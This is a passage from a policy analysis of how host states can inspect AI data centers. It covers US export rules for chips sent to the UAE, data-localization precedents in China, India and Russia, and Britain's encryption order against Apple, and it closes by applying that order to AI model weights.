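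Several of the 2025 duties could put an operator in an awkward position with its host. The operator must have procedures to "address and prevent seizure of chips", with no exception for a lawful seizure by local police. It must ensure that nobody uses the chips for censorship or for arbitrary or unlawful surveillance, even if the customer is the host government. The guidelines also bar it from training the most advanced models outside a list of allied countries without permission from BIS. The UAE was not on that list. Washington had therefore already forbidden some of the large training runs that a host might want to prevent on its territory, but the evidence of compliance would have gone to BIS.

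The penalties give a company good reason to comply. Under the 2025 guidelines, an operator that commits a breach can lose its approval in one country or worldwide, as well as access to future chips and export licences. US law also forbids anyone from using or servicing a chip they know was the subject of an export violation, so a breach can affect chips already installed, even if nobody switches them off remotely.

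American inspectors have no police powers in Abu Dhabi, so they depend on the operator's promise to admit them and on the UAE's willingness to let them work there. The UAE has accepted a similar arrangement at a facility in Abu Dhabi where US customs officers inspect travellers bound for the United States and enforce American law.

### A rule that BIS does not enforce

The validated data-center rule is still in the Code of Federal Regulations in its 2025 form, but BIS has said that it does not enforce the 2025 changes. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace the AI Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. A year later it had not completed the formal steps. On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule that the department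 should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advises companies that the AI Diffusion Rule therefore remains legally in effect, and notes that the government has five years to bring a case over a violation.

BIS confirmed its non-enforcement policy at the end of May in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), but said that one older requirement still applies. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country need a licence to receive advanced chips, wherever they are located. For example, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Dubai needs one.

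If BIS formally withdraws the AI Diffusion Rule, the October 2024 version of the data-center scheme could return. It is less clear which version an operator applying today would have to meet. The question now has little practical importance for the approved firms in the UAE, because they can receive the same chips without joining the scheme.

### What approved firms still have to do

The July 2026 rule moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, the group with the most favourable access to exceptions from US export licensing. The change mostly widens access to those exceptions, as Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) points out, although news reports described it as making sensitive goods licence-free. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) keeps the licence requirement for advanced AI chips going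 to the UAE, unless the receiving company and all end users are on an approved list.

The list covers UAE government agencies, G42 and its affiliate Core42, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Other companies can apply, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide. Neither state ownership nor a contract with a UAE government agency is enough to qualify.

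Approved firms still need a licence to pass chips to an unapproved firm, even inside the UAE. They also remain subject to the general export rules on dangerous uses and users. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) advises companies to keep checking end users, end uses and sanctions lists, and to keep records. Much of this work falls to the exporter, which may be in California and may never see the data center.

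The July rule does not require approved firms to guard their data halls, vet their staff, log workloads, report their customers or admit American inspectors. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities to monitor trade in sensitive goods. The officer's work is useful for finding missing chips, but much less useful for learning what the chips that are still in place are computing.

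It is harder to tell whether licence conditions still apply to chips that arrived before July. The July rule does not directly address the conditions in Microsoft's or G42's individual licences. Just Security treats the earlier licences as no longer applying. The 2024 data-center rule supports this reading by analogy, since it releases a validated operator from conditions on particular goods once those goods no longer need a licence. The agreement between Microsoft and G42 is a private contract, so it may still impose similar duties even if the licence conditions no longer apply.

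### G42's voluntary controls

G42 developed its own set of controls, the Regulated Technology Environment, under the guidance of the US and UAE governments. G42 lists physical and digital access controls, staff screening, continuous logging and measures to separate regulated computing from other work. Khaleej Times' *US approves advanced AI chip sale to UAE company G42* describes the system as approved under BIS guidelines, but G42 has published no details beyond this general list.

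The UAE joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on technology supply chains, in January 2026. G42 then announced an addition called the Common Operating Picture, which is meant to verify where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorized. G42 also plans to track the use of its clusters cryptographically, down to individual tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Its announcement describes all this as an intention. The UAE Embassy, which is promoting the partnership, says G42 is piloting the system and that it gives "US partners" real-time visibility.

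If the system works as the embassy describes, it could show more about workloads than the half-yearly reports BIS asked for in 2024. G42 has not explained how the tracking would distinguish training from inference, or whether an outsider could detect a workload that G42 had left out. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, welcomed the system but called it voluntary, so G42 could presumably change or abandon it without breaching a licence. G42's announcement mentions channels to "relevant regulatory authorities" without limiting them to American ones, so an Emirati regulator could ask for the same information.

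### Washington's case, Emirati complaints and the critics

In its 2024 rule, BIS reasoned that advanced chips can train models that help an adversary's armed forces or make it easier to develop cyber, chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Refusing all exports would protect the chips but give up the benefits of AI in friendly countries, so BIS wanted to send them to operators it could vet and inspect. In 2026 it gave more weight to the alliance with the UAE, citing the country's military cooperation against Iran, its investments in the United States and its own export controls. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) lists setting a regulatory precedent among the benefits to the United States of the November 2025 approvals.

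Emirati officials have publicly embraced the controls. Their embassy calls the partnership a "gold standard", and Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, welcomed the November approval as a sign of confidence between the governments. Their known complaints seem to have been about delay. Just Security reports growing frustration among Emirati leaders while disputes inside the Trump administration stalled the chips. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year and received approval for 35,000. The Commerce Department reportedly also pressed the UAE to deliver on its investment pledges before authorizing sales. The UAE had a strong reason not to argue about inspections while it was waiting for the chips.

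Critics in the United States think Washington has given up too much. Just Security argues that the July rule removed limits on Chinese customers' remote use of Emirati data centers, because those limits were in the licences. It also expects model weights to become harder to protect, since the US government can now see less and has less authority to intervene. It argues that the UAE made no new security commitments in return. It adds that the Trump family has financial ties to G42's royal owner, and that the rule encourages companies to build within range of Iranian missiles. Amazon's servers in the UAE and Bahrain had been offline since early March.

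The criticism about remote use is persuasive because the approved list controls who receives a chip, and the July rule does not mention customers who rent one over the internet. A Chinese company in Dubai would need a licence to buy chips that it might be able to rent from a neighbour without one. The same problem arises in Malaysia and Indonesia. The agreement with Microsoft and G42's own controls may close this gap, but outsiders cannot check the agreement, and G42's controls are voluntary.

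The approval for G42 and Core42 expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise, so the US government can still ask for conditions in exchange for continued access. This makes Just Security's description of G42's access as "near-unfettered" less convincing.

### An Emirati inspector at the door

None of the published documents forbids a host-state inspector from entering a data center, reading its logs or testing a model, and none gives an inspector the right to do so. Whether the operator must cooperate depends on Emirati law and on how far the UAE is willing to press an American company. The table separates what US export rules restrict from what they leave to the operator.

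| What the inspector wants to do | Restrictions in US export rules | Left to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the server hall | Microsoft's 2024 licence reportedly barred certain people. The 2025 guidelines require vetting for unescorted access. | Whether to admit and escort anyone else |
| Read chip inventories and usage logs | None in the published rules | Whether to share them |
| Test a running model through its normal interface | None specific to host inspectors | Whether to provide an account and technical help |
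| Copy an advanced model's weights to a government server | The 2025 guidelines would normally forbid it without permission from BIS, but BIS does not enforce them. | Whether to agree, if the model's developer also consents |
| Take a chip away for examination | The 2024 rule did not allow a transfer to another party. The July 2026 rule allows UAE government agencies to receive chips without a licence. | Whether to hand it over voluntarily |

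An Emirati ministry official would not belong to any of the groups that Microsoft reportedly had to exclude. It is less clear whether the ban would cover a Chinese engineer on the same inspection team. Axios first describes the ban as covering personnel from embargoed countries, but its more detailed list mentions people physically in China, the Chinese government and employees of organizations headquartered in China. An engineer employed by an Emirati ministry might not belong to any of those groups, but Microsoft might refuse entry anyway because it would bear the penalty for a mistake. Such cases could be common in the UAE, which relies heavily on foreign specialists. One workforce report cited by Just Security estimated that only about 15% of the country's AI talent had studied there.

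Logs should be easier to obtain. An operator that followed the 2024 scheme would already have prepared a customer list and a description of each customer's use for BIS. The UAE could require the same report, because the American communications statute appears to allow operators to give customer records to a foreign government. Since July 2026, approved firms have not had to prepare the report for BIS under the data-center scheme, which weakens the UAE's position slightly because it would have to require the report from scratch.

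An inspector can question a model to learn, for example, whether it gives instructions for making a weapon. To examine the weights directly, the inspector would need help from the model's developer, probably OpenAI at Stargate UAE. The 2025 guidelines would also require the operator to restrict any connection through which someone could extract the weights in six months or less. They would still allow controlled tests inside the data center.

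Handing over hardware has become easier if a government agency does the work itself. If the agency sent a chip to a private laboratory or a university, the recipient might need its own approval, because the July exemption does not cover an agency's contractors or grantees. A host with few technical staff would soon face this limit.

The secrecy of the licences may obstruct inspectors more than any published rule. An operator that wants to keep inspectors out can claim that its licence forbids their entry, and inspectors who have not seen the licence cannot check. A host could address this before construction by withholding permits until it has seen every licence condition that affects access, or has written confirmation from BIS that its inspectors may enter.

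### An operator with ties to both governments

The UAE is in a better position than most host states. Where G42 runs the servers, the operator is an Emirati company whose chairman is also the official in charge of national security. The government may therefore be able to get information informally that Portugal would need a court order to get from Microsoft. It also helped shape G42's controls, so it probably knows more about the American conditions than the public does.

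This advantage does not automatically extend to the halls that American companies run. At Stargate UAE, G42 should know a lot about the building and its equipment, but that does not give it access to OpenAI's models or training logs. A safety regulator might also struggle to get information from G42 if the national security adviser preferred to keep that information within his office.

G42 may also become an American company with mostly American investors, as Emirati officials have reportedly promised. Under the July rule, G42 and Core42 must reapply to keep their approval if they have not become US companies by 6 April 2027. If G42 does become one, the United States will be able to claim jurisdiction over the UAE's most important AI company based on its nationality, and it will be easier for American courts to order G42 to produce data held in Abu Dhabi.

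## Data-localization laws in China, India and Russia

States without the UAE's informal ties to an operator have tried to get comparable access through legislation. China, India and Russia each have data-localization laws, which require foreign companies to store or process certain data inside the country. These laws cover personal and payment data, but they are useful precedents for a host that wants an AI operator to keep its records where local inspectors can access them.

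### China: a state-owned company takes over iCloud

China approved its Cybersecurity Law in November 2016, and it took effect in June 2017. The law required companies to keep all "personal information and important data" collected in China inside the country, as The New York Times reported in *Censorship, Surveillance and Profits* (2021). The Hacker News' *Apple Moves iCloud Data and Encryption Keys for Chinese Users to China* (2018) describes a narrower rule that applied to "critical information infrastructure operators". Apple's China team warned the chief executive, Tim Cook, that the government could shut down iCloud, the company's storage and backup service. Cook agreed to move Chinese customers' data without waiting to learn whether Apple counted as such an operator.

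To comply with Chinese cloud-computing rules, Apple gave up the operation of its iCloud service in China as well as control over the data's location. It handed the service to Guizhou-Cloud Big Data (GCBD), which belongs to the government of Guizhou province, on 28 February 2018, according to Caixin Global's *Apple Hands Off China iCloud Data Operations* (2018). GCBD was to manage a new $1 billion data center in the province with technical support from Apple. By July, it had moved the data to servers belonging to China Telecom, another state-owned company, MacRumors (2018) reported. Amazon, IBM and Microsoft have made similar arrangements with local companies for their Chinese clouds, according to Data Center Dynamics.

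Apple encrypts what its customers store in iCloud but holds the keys to most of it. It used to keep those keys in the United States. In older guidelines for police in the Asia-Pacific region, Apple explained that foreign agencies therefore had to go through the US Justice Department to get the contents of an account. In February 2018, Apple said it would store the keys for Chinese accounts in China for the first time, according to *Apple moves to store iCloud keys in China, raising human rights fears*, a Reuters report carried by the Bangladeshi newspaper The Daily Star.

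In the negotiations, Apple wanted to keep the keys in the United States and Chinese officials wanted them in China, according to The New York Times, which reviewed internal Apple documents and interviewed 17 current and former employees. The first agreement was deliberately vague about where the keys would be kept. Eight months after the law took effect, they were on their way to China, which surprised at least two Apple executives who had worked on the talks. China also refused to approve the French-made devices in which Apple normally stores its keys, so Apple built its own.

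Apple says that it alone controls the keys. Its critics point out that GCBD's employees have physical control of the servers, while Apple's staff mostly monitor them from abroad. Both can be right, because a company can design a device so that only its own engineers can use the keys inside, and still be unable to stop the people in the building from opening or attacking it. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security researcher who reviewed the documents for the newspaper, was convinced that the Chinese authorities could break in. The plans he saw, from early 2020, based the new devices on an older version of the iPhone's software and on cheap hardware designed for the Apple TV. Apple replied that the documents were partly out of date and that its Chinese data centers had its most advanced protections.

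The authorities may not need to break in, because the change of operator also gave them a legal way around the American ban on giving message contents to foreign governments. Since the handover, Apple has directed requests for Chinese customers' iCloud data to GCBD, a Chinese company. A person who helped create the arrangement told the Times that Apple believes this protects it from liability under American law. Under Apple's *iCloud operated by GCBD Terms and Conditions*, last revised in September 2026, customers also agree that GCBD "may have access to data" they store and may disclose it under applicable law. China therefore has a practical way around the ban, which stops Portuguese or Norwegian police, although an American court might still ask how much of the service Apple really runs.

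### What the Chinese authorities obtained

None of the documents the Times reviewed showed that the government had gained access to the data. Apple's figures suggest that formal disclosure has become much more common. In the three years before the Cybersecurity Law took effect, Apple gave the Chinese authorities no iCloud contents and challenged 42 requests for them. In the three years afterward, it provided contents in nine cases and challenged three requests. Apple's transparency report for the second half of 2025 lists 441 requests from mainland China about customer accounts. Apple provided contents, such as photos or backups, in response to 293 of them.

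That is about two-thirds of the Chinese requests. German authorities made 3,121 requests in the same six months and received contents in two cases. The comparison is consistent with a local operator making disclosure easier, but does not prove it. Brazil, which has no equivalent of GCBD, received contents in response to 1,942 requests, and American authorities received them in response to 7,845. Apple's counting rules refer to requests that Apple receives and do not mention GCBD, so the Chinese figure could be too low if GCBD answers some requests itself.

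People close to Apple told the Times that Chinese authorities often do not request iCloud data because they already watch their citizens in many other ways.

Customers can now limit what GCBD is able to disclose by turning on Advanced Data Protection, an option in the current terms that encrypts backups, photos, notes and stored files so that only the customer's own devices can unlock them. iMore's *iCloud's new end-to-end encryption feature is coming to China* reported an interview in which Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, said the option would come to China. When Apple withdrew it from new users in Britain, the company said it was still available to everyone else in the world. A Chinese official who seizes a server in China holding these files gets unreadable data, even though a state-owned company runs the server. However, the option is off by default and does not cover e-mail.

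### India: supervisory access to payment data

India instead acted through its financial regulator, the Reserve Bank of India. On 6 April 2018, the Reserve Bank sent a circular, *Storage of Payment System Data* (2018), to every authorized payment company and bank in the country. The regulator wrote that it needed "unfettered supervisory access" to the data that these companies and their suppliers held, and gave them six months to start storing all of it "only in India".

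The circular covers the full details of each transaction. The Reserve Bank of India's later answers to companies' questions, also titled *Storage of Payment System Data*, list customers' names and identity numbers, account details, passwords and PINs, and the time and amount of each payment. A company may still process a payment abroad, but must delete the foreign copy within one business day or 24 hours, whichever comes first. For a cross-border payment, it may also keep a copy of the domestic part abroad. It needs the Reserve Bank's approval to share data with a foreign regulator.

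Companies had to report their compliance by 15 October 2018 and submit an audit report by the end of the year. The auditor had to be on a list kept by CERT-In, the government's computer emergency response team, and the company's board had to approve the report. The audit covers storage, database maintenance, backups and security. An auditor can check fairly easily that a database in Mumbai is complete, but certifying that no copy remains abroad is much harder because the auditor has to rely on what the company reveals about its systems in other countries.

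Neither document requires companies to give the Reserve Bank their encryption keys or a live feed of transactions. The data stays with the company until the Reserve Bank asks for it. The bank can compel an answer because the Payment and Settlement Systems Act of 2007 lets it demand documents and inspect premises, and because nobody can run a payment system in India without the bank's authorization.

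The bank used that authorization against three American card networks in 2021. It barred American Express and Diners Club from adding new domestic customers from 1 May, and Mastercard from 22 July, because it judged that they had not followed the storage rule. Existing cards continued to work. The bank lifted the ban on Diners Club in November 2021 and the bans on the other two in June and August 2022, once it was satisfied that each company complied.

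These bans were a well-chosen penalty. Cutting the networks off completely would have left millions of Indian cardholders unable to pay, so a threat to do it would have been hard to believe. A ban on new customers slowed the companies' growth for as long as it lasted but didn't affect existing cardholders. A host could likewise forbid the operator of an AI data center to add tenants or install more chips until it produced the required records, instead of threatening to cut the power.

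Indian critics have attacked the reasoning behind the rule. An article in The Wire rejects the assumption that data security depends on location, and attributes the policy partly to the central bank's search for legitimacy. The criticism is sound on security, because a badly protected database in Mumbai is no safer than one in Virginia. It has less force against the aim of supervision, because an inspector who can visit the database does not have to wait for a foreign headquarters to send an extract or for a foreign court to allow it.

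### Russia: the companies that refused

Russia's localization law, Federal Law 242-FZ, dates from July 2014 and took effect on 1 September 2015. It amended the country's main privacy law, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. Companies had to process Russian citizens' personal data primarily in databases in Russia, according to the Russian law firm EPAM (2016). They also had to tell the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, where the servers were, according to the American firm ZwillGen. Dechert (2016) wrote that the law applied to foreign companies too, and that "processing" covered almost anything a company could do with data, from collecting it to deleting it.

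Roskomnadzor had reviewed about 1,500 websites by the time it acted against LinkedIn, the American professional network. LinkedIn had more than six million registered users in Russia (Fortune, 2016) but kept their data outside the country. Roskomnadzor also accused it of processing information about people who had never registered. A Moscow court ruled against the company in August 2016, and a higher court upheld the ruling on 10 November. A week later, Roskomnadzor put LinkedIn on its register of violators and ordered telecommunications companies to block the site, according to Elterman's *Why LinkedIn was banned in Russia*.

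The following March, LinkedIn told the authorities that it would not move the data. Roskomnadzor said the company had confirmed its "lack of interest" in the Russian market, according to bne IntelliNews' *LinkedIn banned in Russia* (2017). Russia had enforced its law and its citizens had lost the service, but their existing profiles were still on foreign servers, and the state had no more access to LinkedIn's data than before.

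At the time, the block was also the only serious penalty. EPAM wrote in December 2016 that Russia could not fine foreign companies, although Dechert listed fines among the law's sanctions. In 2019, Moscow courts did fine Facebook and Twitter, but only 3,000 roubles each, less than $50. Parliament then raised the maximum to 6 million roubles for a first offence and 18 million for a repeat, and in February 2020 a court fined the same two companies 4 million roubles each, about $63,000. Moscow courts also fined Google and WhatsApp in the next two years. These sums are trivial for companies of that size, and paying them did not put any data on a Russian server.

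Since 1 July 2025, Russia has forbidden companies that collect its citizens' personal data to record or store it first in a database abroad. This replaces a looser duty to use Russian databases. The change matters most to companies that still have staff, property or customers in Russia, because Roskomnadzor can inspect them and knows where their servers are from the locations they have had to report. A company that has left the country faces little risk from the change.

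### Where the access came from

The three cases differ mainly in what the state could use against the company and in who held the data afterward.

| | China (iCloud) | India (card payments) | Russia (personal data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the servers | A company owned by a provincial government | The payment company or its supplier | The foreign company or its supplier |
| Where the keys are | In China, under Apple's control according to Apple | The rule does not specify | The main duties are to store data and report where it is |
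| How the state checks | State employees work in the data center | Approved auditors report to the central bank | The regulator reviews companies |
| What a company risks by refusing | Losing iCloud in China | Losing new customers | Fines or a block |
| Main source of access | The local operator and local keys | The central bank's supervisory powers | Physical reach over servers, if the company complies |

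Local storage by itself helped the state least. It put the machines within reach of the police, but a seized server is of little use if the files are encrypted and the keys are abroad. Keeping the keys in China made the data there readable, at least the data of customers without Advanced Data Protection. The authorities could also give orders to the local operator, which was not subject to American law.

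The companies would not have moved their data without the threat of losing the market. Apple was earning $55 billion a year in the region when the Times investigated, and Chinese workers assembled nearly all of its products. LinkedIn, by contrast, could do without its six million Russian users. If a host state copies the Chinese model without China's economic weight, companies may therefore refuse to move their data, as LinkedIn did in Russia.

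AI data centers change this calculation somewhat. Many of Microsoft's customers at Sines are presumably outside Portugal, so a threat to close the Portuguese market would not worry the company much. But the building and its grid connection are harder to replace than a group of users, so a host can gain leverage by restricting expansion at the site.

### Why a training run is harder to localize

Once a customer's iCloud photo is on a server in Guizhou, someone with the key can copy it and examine it years later. A training run ends after days or months, leaving the weights, intermediate copies of the weights, bills and whatever logs the operator and its tenant chose to write. If they wrote no detailed log, or deleted it, a law on where to store logs does not give the regulator a detailed record of the run.

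If India extended its payment rule to AI data centers, it could define the records in advance, as the Reserve Bank did, and require every operator to log the tenant, start and end times, and number of accelerators for each large job. The operator would have to keep the log in India, let an approved auditor examine it, and have its board sign the result. A local subsidiary could then no longer claim that the logs were at headquarters abroad.

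The log would still be the operator's own account of what its machines had done. Card networks also report on themselves, but other companies hold matching records. The cardholder's bank and the merchant's bank both record a card payment, and the Reserve Bank's rule covers the banks as well as the card networks. If Mastercard left a payment out of its database, the regulator could find it in a bank's. When an AI developer trains a model on its own servers, no second company has to record the job. If the developer rents the servers, it and the operator both have records, but the developer may be abroad and may want to hide the run as much as the operator does.

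An auditor could look for jobs missing from the log. If the log accounted for only half the hours the chips were running, the operator would have to explain the other half. But the auditor would need a record of running hours that the operator had not written, and the readily available counters come from the operator's own software. A false label would be even harder to catch, because an operator could list a training run as inference while recording the correct tenant, times and chip count.

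This is a stronger version of an argument that the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, makes about cloud computing in general. Its *Cloudbusting* argues that when governments decide whether to trust a cloud, they should set criteria that verifiably improve security rather than start from where the data is located. It notes that providers centrally control the design, testing and maintenance of their hardware and software. A provider with that much control can comply fully with a storage rule and still decide what its machines record.

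China's approach would solve part of the problem, because a local operator would write the logs instead of the foreign company. But like any cloud provider, the operator would see only part of what its tenants were running, and it would depend on the foreign company for software and updates, much as GCBD depends on Apple for technical support. Few foreign AI companies would accept a local operator in return for access to a market smaller than China's.

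Weights are files that someone can copy and keep, so they are more like photos than a training run is. A host could require a developer to store a copy of any model trained in the country there. It could hardly ban copies elsewhere, the way India does for payment data, because a developer that serves customers around the world needs the weights in many data centers at once. As with iCloud, only whoever held the keys could read the local copy.

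### The human-rights objection

Human-rights groups object that access intended for supervision also serves surveillance. Amnesty International argues that GCBD must comply when the authorities ask about a user in a criminal investigation, and that it has few legal ways, if any, to refuse. Tech Wire Asia's *Privacy concerns raised as Apple moves iCloud keys to China* reports that activists feared the authorities would use the data to track down dissidents. Apple said that it had argued against applying the law to iCloud and lost, and that it had built no backdoors. The German broadcaster DW considered the assurance about backdoors largely irrelevant, since the authorities could now get the data through a Chinese legal order.

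Chinese officials say the law protects residents' data from foreign governments, and France gives a similar reason for its SecNumCloud certificate. The reason is fair in both countries. But moving the data changes which government can read it most easily, so the benefit to a customer depends on which government they have more reason to fear. A Chinese dissident, for example, was safer when Chinese police had to persuade the US Justice Department before they could get the data.

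The lack of proof that China has taken data outside formal requests does not answer the objection. Before 2018, someone outside the Chinese government could review a request and refuse it, and Apple challenged 42 requests in three years. That check has largely gone, and users cannot find out how often the authorities have exploited this.

For an AI regulator, the risk depends heavily on which records the law covers. People tell chatbots about their health, their politics and their colleagues, so a rule that kept all prompts and their encryption keys in the country would create an archive at least as revealing as iCloud. The regulator could instead use tenant names, job times and chip counts to look for unreported training runs. These records contain no conversations, but they can still expose a newspaper or an opposition group that rents its own servers. The host state would need to limit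 which agencies could see them and let tenants challenge their use in court.

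## Britain's order that Apple give access to encrypted data

Britain has tried to get access to iCloud data for which Apple has no keys, by ordering the company to maintain the ability to read it. The location of the servers did not appear to matter in the dispute, because the British power extends to companies and actions abroad. China, by contrast, made iCloud data easier for its authorities to read by having Apple keep the keys in China.

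### How end-to-end encryption locks out the provider

Computer Weekly's *Apple’s appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal over the UK’s encryption ‘backdoor’* explains that, by default, Apple keeps a set of keys for each iCloud account in Britain, as it does in China. Apple can therefore restore a customer's photos if she loses her phone, and can read them if the police bring a warrant. Advanced Data Protection (ADP), the option that limits what Apple's Chinese partner can disclose, uses end-to-end encryption, in which the customer's devices create the keys and Apple keeps none. Apple's servers only store the encrypted files and send them back to the customer. The customer can also choose a contact to unlock them in an emergency.

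### The technical capability notice

Britain's main surveillance law, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, allows the Home Secretary (the interior minister) to give a telecommunications company a technical capability notice. The notice obliges the company to build and maintain the means of carrying out any later warrants. This can include removing encryption that the company has applied. *The Ticker Tape* (Keenan and Basri, 2026) points out that a notice does not itself authorize surveillance. The police or an intelligence agency still need a warrant to read a particular person's files.

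The Home Secretary must first consult the company and conclude that the notice is necessary and proportionate. A judicial commissioner, a senior judge who oversees surveillance, must then approve it. Brian Leveson, who heads these commissioners, approved the notice to Apple, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption*. The company can ask for a review involving a board of industry and government specialists. Its last recourse is the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about surveillance.

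A company that receives a notice needs the Home Secretary's permission to reveal the notice's existence or contents. A notice can require a company outside Britain to act outside Britain, but enforcement abroad is more limited. As Parliament passed it, the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016 (c. 25)* (2016) lets the government seek an injunction against a company abroad only if the notice supports interception warrants or demands for communications data (the records of who contacted whom and when). The data agreement between Britain and the United States does not provide another means of enforcement, because it does not require any company to be able to decrypt data.

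### From the first notice to the tribunal's ruling

On 7 February 2025, the Washington Post reported that Apple had received a notice in January demanding a blanket ability to view fully encrypted material, including that of users outside Britain. The newspaper said the demand had no known precedent in major democracies. It also said Apple would probably stop offering encrypted storage in Britain, but that this would not satisfy a demand for access in other countries.

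Apple withdrew ADP from Britain later that month, without confirming that it had received an order. New customers could no longer turn the setting on. Apple had no keys to unlock existing users' files, so it told them they would have to switch ADP off themselves to keep their iCloud accounts, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*.

The American government objected within weeks. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, wrote on 25 February that she had not known of the order before the press reported it, and that a backdoor into Americans' data would violate their privacy. Two days later, President Trump met the British prime minister and afterwards told The Spectator, "We told them you can't do this." He compared the order to the kind of thing one hears about China.

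The British government tried to keep Apple's legal challenge secret, asking the Investigatory Powers Tribunal to hold a hearing in March without listing it. In *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), the judges called this "a truly extraordinary step" and explained why they had refused. They also published the names of the parties and the subject of the case. Privacy International, the civil-liberties group Liberty and two individuals had filed their own claim the day before the hearing.

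The judges planned to hear both claims on "assumed facts", which would let lawyers argue in public without anyone confirming them. Computer Weekly reported that a filing from August 2025 described a duty to disclose several categories of data from a cloud backup service, potentially including encryption keys, photographs and metadata. The duty covered users worldwide and was not limited to ADP. Apple had to remove encryption where this was "reasonably practicable", according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*.

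On 19 August, Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' encrypted data. In early September, the Home Office issued another order, this time covering only British users, according to Ars Technica's *UK once again demands backdoor to Apple’s encrypted cloud storage* (2025). British officials told the Financial Times that Washington was no longer pressing them to withdraw it. On 6 October, the tribunal dismissed Apple's claim with both sides' agreement, because of a "change in circumstances".

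ADP did not return to Britain, and Apple brought a second claim in July 2026. The Home Office still refused to say whether a notice existed. The Information Commissioner, who rules on freedom-of-information complaints, had accepted that refusal in February, according to the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026).

On 19 November 2026, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) confirmed that the Home Secretary had given Apple a notice, although the Home Secretary had argued that even confirming this would damage national security. The judges inferred that the government had already authorized officials to brief journalists about the notice (Crane, 2026). The government had also allowed Apple to brief members of the US administration. Two members of Congress complained in a letter to the tribunal that the same permission barred Apple from discussing the details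 with Congress.

Keenan and Basri describe the ruling as the first time a British court has confirmed, against the government's wishes, that a specific surveillance order exists. The notice's terms remain secret, so the evidence that it covers only British users still comes from press reports. The tribunal expects to hold the trial on whether the notice is lawful in the first half of 2027, more than two years after the first order.

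### What Britain could demand, what Apple could supply and what Britain obtained

British law probably allows the government to demand a great deal, though no court has ruled on how much. The Act expressly covers encryption that a company applies to its customers' data. The government can argue that ADP qualifies because Apple designed it and supplies the software. Apple can answer that removing it is not "reasonably practicable" when only the customers have the keys. The reported change from a worldwide order to one limited to Britain seems to have come from American pressure, since no judge had ruled that the first order went too far.

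Apple could produce readable files from an account with the default setting, but only encrypted files from one with ADP. This limit comes from Apple's current design, which Apple could in principle change. It writes the software on every iPhone, so it could send out an update that copied a customer's keys to its own servers. Apple says that it has never built a backdoor or master key and never will.

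Britain obtained part of what it reportedly demanded. British customers who set up iCloud today get the default encryption, which Apple can remove when it receives a warrant. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, considers this effective compliance, while Computer Weekly describes the withdrawal of ADP as a refusal to comply. The views differ partly because there were two orders. Withdrawing ADP in Britain fell far short of a worldwide demand, but it could come close to satisfying an order limited to British users. After the November ruling, a government spokesperson said the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the police and intelligence agencies.

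There is no public evidence that Britain has read any file protected by ADP. Keenan and Basri write that the setting is unavailable to British users who had not activated it before the withdrawal, which suggests that earlier users still have it. A criminal who turned on ADP before the withdrawal may therefore be better protected than a new customer. Apple's iMessage and FaceTime remain end-to-end encrypted in Britain, according to TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order*.

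### The case for access and the case against it

The government argues that terrorists, child abusers and organized criminals should not be able to put evidence beyond the reach of a warrant. A judge can already authorize a search of a suspect's home, car or parcels, and ministers see no reason to treat a cloud account differently. They add that officials never get direct access to a company's systems, and that elected governments and independent judges should make these decisions rather than company boards. DIGIT reported that agencies could seek warrants against particular people or groups, but that the notice would not support bulk surveillance.

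According to Martin, technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued in 2018 that criminals would not simply change services once they learned that the police had access. If they are right, access would remain useful after it became public, and the government has less reason to keep the existence of a notice secret.

Security specialists object that nobody can build access that only the police can use. More than 200 experts, companies and campaign groups signed a letter in February 2025 warning that hostile states and criminals could exploit the same weakness, according to Computer Weekly's *Apple IPT appeal against “back door” encryption order is test case*. They added that government employees also rely on end-to-end encryption in their private lives, where it helps protect them from blackmail. Many specialists expect the government to seek similar access to WhatsApp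 and Signal if it wins against Apple.

The comparison with a house search is imperfect because a search warrant affects one home, whereas a notice changes a product for everyone who uses it, including people no agency will ever investigate. But the danger also depends on how the company responds. When Apple withdrew ADP, it left new British customers with the default setting most of its customers already use. They lost an extra protection, but Apple did not build a new way into their accounts. The experts' warning applies much more strongly to a secretly altered ADP, because users would keep trusting it with their most sensitive files.

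### The same order addressed to an AI operator

An AI company can seldom claim, as Apple does for ADP, that it is unable to read what it stores. Suppose an American developer runs its own model in a data center near London and encrypts the weights on disk. When a server starts, it requests a key, decrypts the weights and loads them into the accelerators' memory to answer requests. The developer cannot leave the only key with its users, because its own servers have to compute with the weights. Hardware that isolates data during processing can reduce the number of people able to read the weights, but the developer still decides which software receives the key. Its position resembles Apple's under the default iCloud setting.

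If the developer rents the servers from a cloud company and manages the encryption keys itself, the cloud company can more credibly say that it is unable to comply. Britain would then have to address its order to the developer.

An order that a company could technically obey can still fail if people abroad control the keys. For example, servers in London might receive a key only after engineers in California approve the request. An order to the British subsidiary would then achieve nothing. An order to the American parent would reach people who could unlock the model weights, but Britain would have to enforce it mainly through the company's staff, property and business in Britain.

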